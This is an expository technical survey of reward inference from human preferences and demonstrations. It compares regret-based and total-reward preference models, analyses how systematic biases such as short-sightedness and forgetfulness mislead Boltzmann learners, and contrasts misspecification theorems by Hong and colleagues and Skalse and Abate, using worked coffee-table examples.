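Researchers often ask people to compare short clips instead of complete trajectories, and usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best decisions:

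regret = V\*(start) − [reward during the clip + V\*(end)]

V\* is the highest total reward obtainable from a position onwards. Suppose the cup is 60 cm from its goal, each centimetre it moves gives a reward of −1, and the laptop is out of the way. In the first clip the cup moves 20 cm towards the goal, and in the second it moves 20 cm away. Both clips have a total reward of −20, so a model based on total reward predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 40, so with β = 0.1 the regret model predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time. For complete trajectories with the same start, regret is V\* at the start minus the total reward, so the two models agree, at least when the environment isn't random.

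Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game on a grid, and 50 of them gave a total of 1,812 preferences between clips. The loss for each held-out preference was the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. It averaged 0.62 for total reward, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for a typical answer. Regret's advantage over total reward is small for each answer but adds up over many answers. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people's preferences depended on where the clips began and ended, which total reward alone can't explain.

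With between 18 and about 90 preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the total-reward model did. With several hundred, both models succeeded. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

Part of the reason is that preferences based on total reward leave more of the reward function undetermined. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no preference between clips of equal length. But if the reward for each step was originally −1, it becomes +1, and a robot that maximises this reward will avoid reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences always determine which policies are optimal if they are based on regret, but not always if they are based on total reward.

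The two models also differ in whether luck affects the predicted preference. If a clip shows the earlier gamble of sliding the cup across the table, and the cup arrives upright, the reward is 4. The total-reward model with β = 1 then predicts that people will prefer the clip to the safe route, worth 1, 95% of the time. The regret model uses the slide's average reward of 0, so it predicts 27% whether or not the cup arrives upright.

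The regret model assumes that people recognise the best decisions. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) relax this assumption by adding the reward a person expects after a clip to the clip's total reward. They show that a learner can still infer the person's goals, whatever the person expects. *SP3O* (2026) similarly adds a value for the clip's last state. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people also judge a language model's unfinished reasoning by where it is likely to lead.

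Other evidence against total reward is weaker. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that in some comparisons, most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy, even though the screen displayed the totals. This is evidence against total reward but not for regret, since neither model has a term for clumsiness.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's preferences follow regret but the learner assumes they follow total reward. The learner then learns how much worse each step is than the best available one, and treats that as the reward. If transitions are deterministic, this learned reward equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V\* as the potential. It leads the robot along the same routes if the table stays the same, but if the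 goal moves, it still draws the robot towards the old one.

A designer can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to compare clips by one rule or the other, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training brought answers closer to the intended model (p < 0.01). When people moved to a different game, only the training in total reward still had a significant effect. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers slightly towards total reward (p < 0.05). These p-values were again calculated as if answers from the same person were independent, so they probably overstate the evidence.

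In the second game, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the total-reward model fitted the answers of people trained in total reward. This supports Knox and colleagues' finding, though the two teams overlap and both used grid games with rewards that participants had just learned. Training people to match the model doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. In the first game, the group trained in total reward followed that rule closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers led to poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that total reward leaves.

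## When human errors are systematic

Training people to match the learner's likelihood, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, is harder when the mismatch comes from a habit people don't notice. Someone who always underestimates how far a cup will slide, or always gives too little weight to later outcomes, makes a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction under the same circumstances. A learner can average out random errors with more data because they differ from one attempt to the next, but more data doesn't remove a systematic error and usually makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

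### Short-sightedness that looks like a preference

Suppose the careful person, with θ = (2, 1), is short-sighted. The extra length of a wide route is an immediate nuisance, but the clearance helps only later, when the cup passes the laptop. The person discounts that later benefit to 40% of its value, and so chooses as if the clearance weight were 0.8. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Trajectory | True reward | Reward as it seems when choosing | Share of trips | Share without short-sightedness |
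|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −80 | −92 | 25% | 0.6% |
| Middle | −50 | −86 | 45% | 12% |
| Wide | −30 | −90 | 30% | 88% |

A Boltzmann learner that can choose the clearance weight will settle on 0.8, which reproduces these frequencies exactly. Further trips across the same table can't expose the mistake, because the model's predictions are correct. The robot then carries the cup along the middle trajectory, and the person loses 20 units of reward on every trip. If the robot considers only the careful and hurried rewards, ten typical trips (three wide, five middle and two direct) are about 1,450 times as likely under the hurried reward as under the careful one.

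Boltzmann noise couldn't produce this pattern, because a careful person without the bias takes the wide trajectory at least as often as any other, however low β is. Short-sightedness changes which trajectory is most frequent.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar case on a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the nearby reward because the other is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

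### When a small mismatch does little harm

No likelihood describes people perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the learner's model assigns, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true parameters θ\* and the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂.

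The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions. For any model, any dataset and any limit on the mismatch between the model and the person's behaviour, however small, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred θ exceeds half its largest possible value. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The person follows the learner's Boltzmann model except when θ is almost zero. The probability density in a tiny window around 1 is then a billion times higher than the model predicts. A learner that sees one choice from this window infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

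If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model is almost perfect on average. The theorem requires each observed action to have the highest probability density, but a narrow spike can have the highest density and still contain very little probability. The proof also places the spikes exactly where the data lie, so it shows that some dataset could mislead the learner, but not that a typical one would. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

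Their encouraging theorem assumes that the log-likelihood is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then, on average over datasets,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, the proof takes only a few steps. Let ℓ(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of the person's behaviour under the learner's model:

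1. At the true parameters, ℓ exceeds the entropy of the person's behaviour by exactly D.
2. No parameters can bring ℓ below that entropy, so ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̂) is at most D.
3. Because ℓ has its minimum at θ̂ and curves upwards by at least c, ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̂) is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖².

Combining the last two steps gives the bound. The argument requires the curvature only in the learner's model, though Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's true behaviour.

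For the short-sighted person, with the clearance weight as the only unknown, D is 1.20 and c is 0.50 over the relevant range. The bound allows a squared error of up to 4.8, and the actual squared error is (2 − 0.8)², or 1.44. If the person counted the later benefit at 95% instead of 40%, the learner would infer a weight of 1.9, which is close enough to 2 for most purposes.

The assumption can fail in simple problems. Suppose that going up leads to two goals, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ, and that the best other option is worth 6. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up therefore supports both low and high values of θ, so the log-likelihood has two peaks.

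Hong and colleagues also bound D by the size of particular biases. If the person discounts the future by a factor γ\* per step and the model assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2|A|R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. Since a D of 1.2 already made the robot choose the wrong route, this guarantee is too loose to be of practical use.

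Their experiments are more reassuring than these constants. On three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small mismatches between the learner's model and the person's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same held in the game Lunar Lander, where simulated players steered a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner had to infer the pad's location. These players either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning the game.

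Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred location shrank as the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human play. This is evidence that real biases need not be adversarial. However, the program averaged over ten people, and the reward had a single unknown parameter. The model also moved in a straight line towards the imitated play, whereas a real designer's model could be wrong in many other directions.

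### When a tiny mismatch does great harm

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the error between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. They remove from each reward any part that can't affect a comparison between policies, such as potential-based shaping, rescale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. The error is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if the rankings are opposite. An error of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

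"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in what the person does. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are both continuous. For any such model, there are two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders but produce almost identical behaviour.

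Rewards close to zero show why. With β = 0.1, the weights (0.002, 0.001) and (−0.002, −0.001) both give each coffee trajectory a probability of about one third, and no probability differs by more than 0.2 percentage points, even though the first weights describe a person who wants clearance and the second describe one who wants to avoid it. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make up nearly all of that size and leave only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

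More surprisingly, they show that a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the person can pause at a coaster on the way, and one version of their reward adds 900 for reaching it and subtracts 1,000 on the next step. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the two amounts cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so this person behaves the same with or without them. A robot that plans with a factor of 0.91 values the pair at −10, or at −10,000 if both amounts are a thousand times larger. Because the person's behaviour is the same in every version, whatever reward the robot infers from it will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

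Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the true and assumed discount factors, however small, can leave an error of about 0.5 or more. This applies to every model in which shaping doesn't affect behaviour, provided that actions affect what happens next. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but their later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

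False beliefs about the environment have the same effect. In the earlier gamble of sliding the cup, stakes of ±4 and ±10,000 both average zero at even odds, so someone who believes the odds are even acts identically under both. If the robot believes the cup arrives upright 51% of the time, sliding is worth 0.08 with the small stakes and 200 with the large ones. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, two rewards that are equivalent on a slippery grid are exact opposites on a grid where nobody slips.

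### Why the verdicts differ

The theorems don't contradict one another, because they measure different errors and consider different sets of rewards.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how rewards rank policies |
| Rewards considered | Parameters that the data determine uniquely | All reward functions, or at least all of some fixed size |
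| Guarantee | On average over datasets | For every reward considered |

Inferring (4, 2) instead of (2, 1) is a sizeable error by the first measure, although both rank every trajectory identically. Confusing (0.002, 0.001) with (−0.002, −0.001) is a negligible error by the same measure, although they rank trajectories in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for choosing this measure and for assuming that a single reward fits the data best.

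The assumption of strong concavity matters even more. If the amounts gained and lost at the coaster are free parameters, they can change together in some ways without affecting behaviour. The log-likelihood is flat along those changes, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. This assumption excludes exactly the rewards on which Skalse and Abate's theorems about discounting and dynamics rely.

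A designer can exclude such rewards by using a few features that all affect behaviour. If the vector of the two weights in the coffee table example has norm one, no combination of weights makes all three trajectories equally good. A small enough change in the choice probabilities can then cause only a small change in the inferred ranking. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must be among those left. A robot that considers only clearance and length avoids the problem with reward shaping, but it can't learn that the person cares about tilt.

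The Boltzmann model also does better if the learner only needs to identify the best policy. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, the action form of the model identifies the best policy for anyone who takes every action with some probability and takes the best ones most often. Many kinds of random error meet this condition, including any wrong value of β. The short-sighted person doesn't meet it, because they choose the middle trajectory most often when the wide one is best.

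### Do the theorems cover distance likelihoods?

None of these papers discusses likelihoods based on the distance from the best trajectory, but the conditions of the theorems show which results apply to them. The theorem about continuous models doesn't apply directly when there are only a few separate routes, because the best route, and so the likelihood, jumps as θ changes. Falling outside the theorem is no advantage, because a distance likelihood can't distinguish rewards that share a best trajectory, so it can't guarantee the right ranking even when its model of error is perfect. Skalse and Abate show that the assumption of perfect optimality fails in the same way.

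The argument about discounting also applies to a distance likelihood. Shaping leaves the best trajectory unchanged under the person's own discount factor, so the extra amounts at the coaster don't change the likelihood. The argument about false beliefs applies for the same reason.

Hong and colleagues' bound can hold for distance likelihoods when the best trajectory varies smoothly with θ. Suppose the best clearance is 20θ cm, the model assumes normally distributed errors with mean zero, and the person's hand always drifts 5 cm too far out. Least squares then overestimates θ by 5/20 = 0.25. The bound is exact here because (2/c) × D equals the squared error, 0.25², for any standard deviation. But if there are only a few separate routes, the log-likelihood is flat between jumps, so the bound doesn't apply.

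Neither family reliably infers the short-sighted person's reward. With free weights, least squares on the ten typical trips selects the middle trajectory, which implies a clearance weight between 0.5 and 1, as the Boltzmann model also does. If the careful and hurried rewards are the only candidates, the exponential distance rule with λ = 0.05 favours the careful one by about 7 to 1. This answer is correct only because the sample happens to contain one more wide trip than direct trips.

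### Building the bias into the likelihood

If the robot knows that the person counts later benefits at 40% of their value, it can divide the apparent weight of 0.8 by 0.4 and recover the true weight of 2. If it assumed 50% instead, it would get 1.6, which still makes the wide trajectory best. Any assumed figure below 80% would lead to the same choice. A robot that models the right kind of bias can therefore choose the right trajectory even if it only knows the size of the bias approximately.

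Chan and colleagues studied this remedy by taking a perfect planner's calculation and changing one part at a time. They simulated short-sighted people by changing the discount factor or the planning horizon, and optimists or people with an illusion of control by changing the transition probabilities. They also simulated people who judge an experience mainly by its best moment, and people who weigh gains and losses in a distorted way.

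The tests of these planners used 20 random problems with ten states, where the learner chose among 64 possible rewards. Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could leave the learner worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming the Boltzmann model. Even modelling short-sightedness with the wrong formula was better than leaving it out.

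Biased behaviour can even reveal more than perfect behaviour, provided that the learner models the bias correctly. With 30 observed actions, every kind of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. In the coffee table example, a perfect planner takes the wide trajectory for every clearance weight above 1. The short-sighted person, if they make no other errors, takes the wide trajectory only for weights above 2.5 and the middle one for weights between 1.25 and 2.5. The learner can therefore tell a weight of 2 from a weight of 20 by watching the short-sighted person, but not by watching the perfect planner. The reverse is true for weights of 0.3 and 1.2, so whether the bias helps depends on which weights are plausible.

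In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead a driver planned while merging. There were four possible rewards, so a learner could gain at most 1.386 nats (2 bits) of information. The last column, which comes from Levine and Koltun's method, measures how closely the direction of the inferred weights matched that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (nats) | Match with true weights |
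|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward. Those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they teach a robot. All the demonstrators were simulated, though, and the learner knew exactly which bias each one had, whereas real people have several biases at once.

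### A distribution over whole policies

A learner can also allow for persistent errors without knowing their cause. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the Boltzmann formula to policies instead of single trajectories or actions:

P(π | θ) ∝ exp(β J(π; θ))

J(π; θ) is the expected total reward of a policy π. The person draws one policy and keeps it, so the same error can recur, and the learner can infer more about that policy from each observed action.

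Suppose passing the laptop on the left is as good as passing it on the right. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts a 50% chance of going left on the next trip, even if the person has gone left nine times in a row. In the policy version, the person has some fixed probability of going left, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first because all these policies earn the same reward. After nine left-hand trips, the predicted chance of another is 10/11, or 91%.

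Laidlaw and Dragan developed the distribution to predict and collaborate with people in a cooking game. It did about as well as models that imitate human data, and it needed far less of that data. Using it to infer rewards would take a lot of computation, because the distribution would have to be computed for every candidate θ over a very large space of policies.

The coffee table example is small enough to test the policy version. Suppose the person has a fixed probability for each trajectory, and β is again 0.1. The short-sighted person's ten trips, which favoured the hurried reward by 1,450 to 1 under the ordinary model, now leave the odds almost even, because the policy version treats the repeated error as one bad habit instead of several independent mistakes. But it also gives less weight to good evidence. Ten wide trips would favour the careful reward by only about 10 to 1, less than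 the 11 to 1 from a single wide trip under the ordinary model. With a higher β, both sets of trips would shift the odds more under the policy version.

### Learning the bias from data

Instead of choosing a bias in advance, a learner could try to infer it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't settle the matter. They treat an explanation as a pair, consisting of a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Many pairs fit the same behaviour exactly. For the short-sighted person's choices, they include:

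- a clearance weight of 0.8 and a planner with no bias
- a clearance weight of 2 and a planner that counts later benefits at 40%
- the same weights with their signs reversed, and a planner that seeks what the reward penalises
- a reward of zero, and a planner that always produces the observed frequencies

Observing more trips can't separate these explanations, since they all make the same predictions. Choosing the simplest one doesn't reliably find the true one either. Reversing the signs twice adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation. The last pair is hardly more complex than a description of the behaviour, while a true account of human preferences and biases could be far more complex. To choose between the explanations, the learner needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour alone.

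Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) supply such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They train a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does across many similar tasks, then use it to infer unknown rewards. In one version, the learner is given the true reward for some of the tasks, so it can observe the bias directly. In another, it initially assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The impossibility result doesn't rule out either version, because both give the learner information beyond the behaviour.

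Chan and colleagues report that learning the bias had very limited benefit over assuming the Boltzmann model. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network being a less reliable planner than an exact algorithm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites Shah and colleagues' study as evidence of significant practical difficulties. A better planning network might therefore make the approach more useful.

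Assigning the person a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do to calibrate β, would settle the coffee example without a neural network. If the designers assign the careful reward and the person still takes the middle trajectory most often, the first explanation is wrong. The designers can then learn the kind of error as well as its size from the calibration, as long as people are as short-sighted about an assigned reward as about their own.

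### Forgetful users

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski model people who act sensibly on faulty memories. The simulated person walks through a T-shaped maze, looks at an object in a side room, and must then choose the arm that contains the same object. At each step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability. The person forms beliefs from the remaining memories and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula given those beliefs.

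Different forgetting rates produce recognisably different behaviour. A person with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At a forgetting rate of 40% per step, the person lingers to collect more observations, and at 70% they return to the side room to check again. Someone who forgets everything immediately guesses without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might infer that people who return to the side room like being there.

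Zhu and colleagues inferred the forgetting rate by simulating many possible memories for each candidate rate and giving more weight to those that made the person's next action probable. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.01 of the true rate. They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It rarely intervened when people remembered well, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told severely forgetful people where to go.

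In this study, the learner knows the reward and infers the limitation, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The people were simulated, and the learner knew how their memory worked apart from the rate. The study shows that a well-specified bias can be identified from behaviour when the reward is known, but not that a learner could infer both at once.

### Demonstrators who all fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not model the errors. Instead, it uses a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. This resembles the cut-off rule on the reward gap, but applies to a person's average behaviour instead of a single trajectory. If the limits are correct, it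 does not matter whether the errors are random or systematic.

The short-sighted person loses 21.4 units per trip on average under the careful reward, which is the true one, and 8.3 under the hurried reward. With a declared limit of 25, the learner keeps both rewards, so it retains the true one but cannot rule out the other. Suppose a second person with the same true reward always takes the wide trajectory and has a limit of 5. The hurried reward would imply a loss of 20 for that person, so the learner rejects it and keeps only the careful one. If the first person's declared limit had been 10, the learner would have rejected the true reward.

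Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. If the limits are tight enough and the demonstrators' combined strengths cover the task, the set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which the maximum-entropy method's error stays large, while their own method's error can be made as small as desired.

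The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and ignored the others, a systematic error caused by ignorance. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return under the learned reward falls below the maximum, so zero would be perfect.

| Number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
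| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy learner hardly improved because, at almost every shortcut, nearly all the demonstrators walked past, and it treated their ignorance of the shortcut as a lack of interest in it. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, both methods improved, reaching 0.002 and 0.330 with 20 demonstrators.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to judge arithmetic solutions from five demonstrators, each competent with only one of five tools. After learning from all five, the model ranked a perfect solution above a slightly flawed one 75% of the time. With maximum entropy, the average was 32%, worse than chance.

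These results depend on the declared limits. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues set the same limit for every demonstrator and used the same fixed β for all of them in the maximum-entropy model. A likelihood that represented each person's ignorance might therefore have done better. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. The designer then has to judge how badly people perform under a reward that is still unknown.
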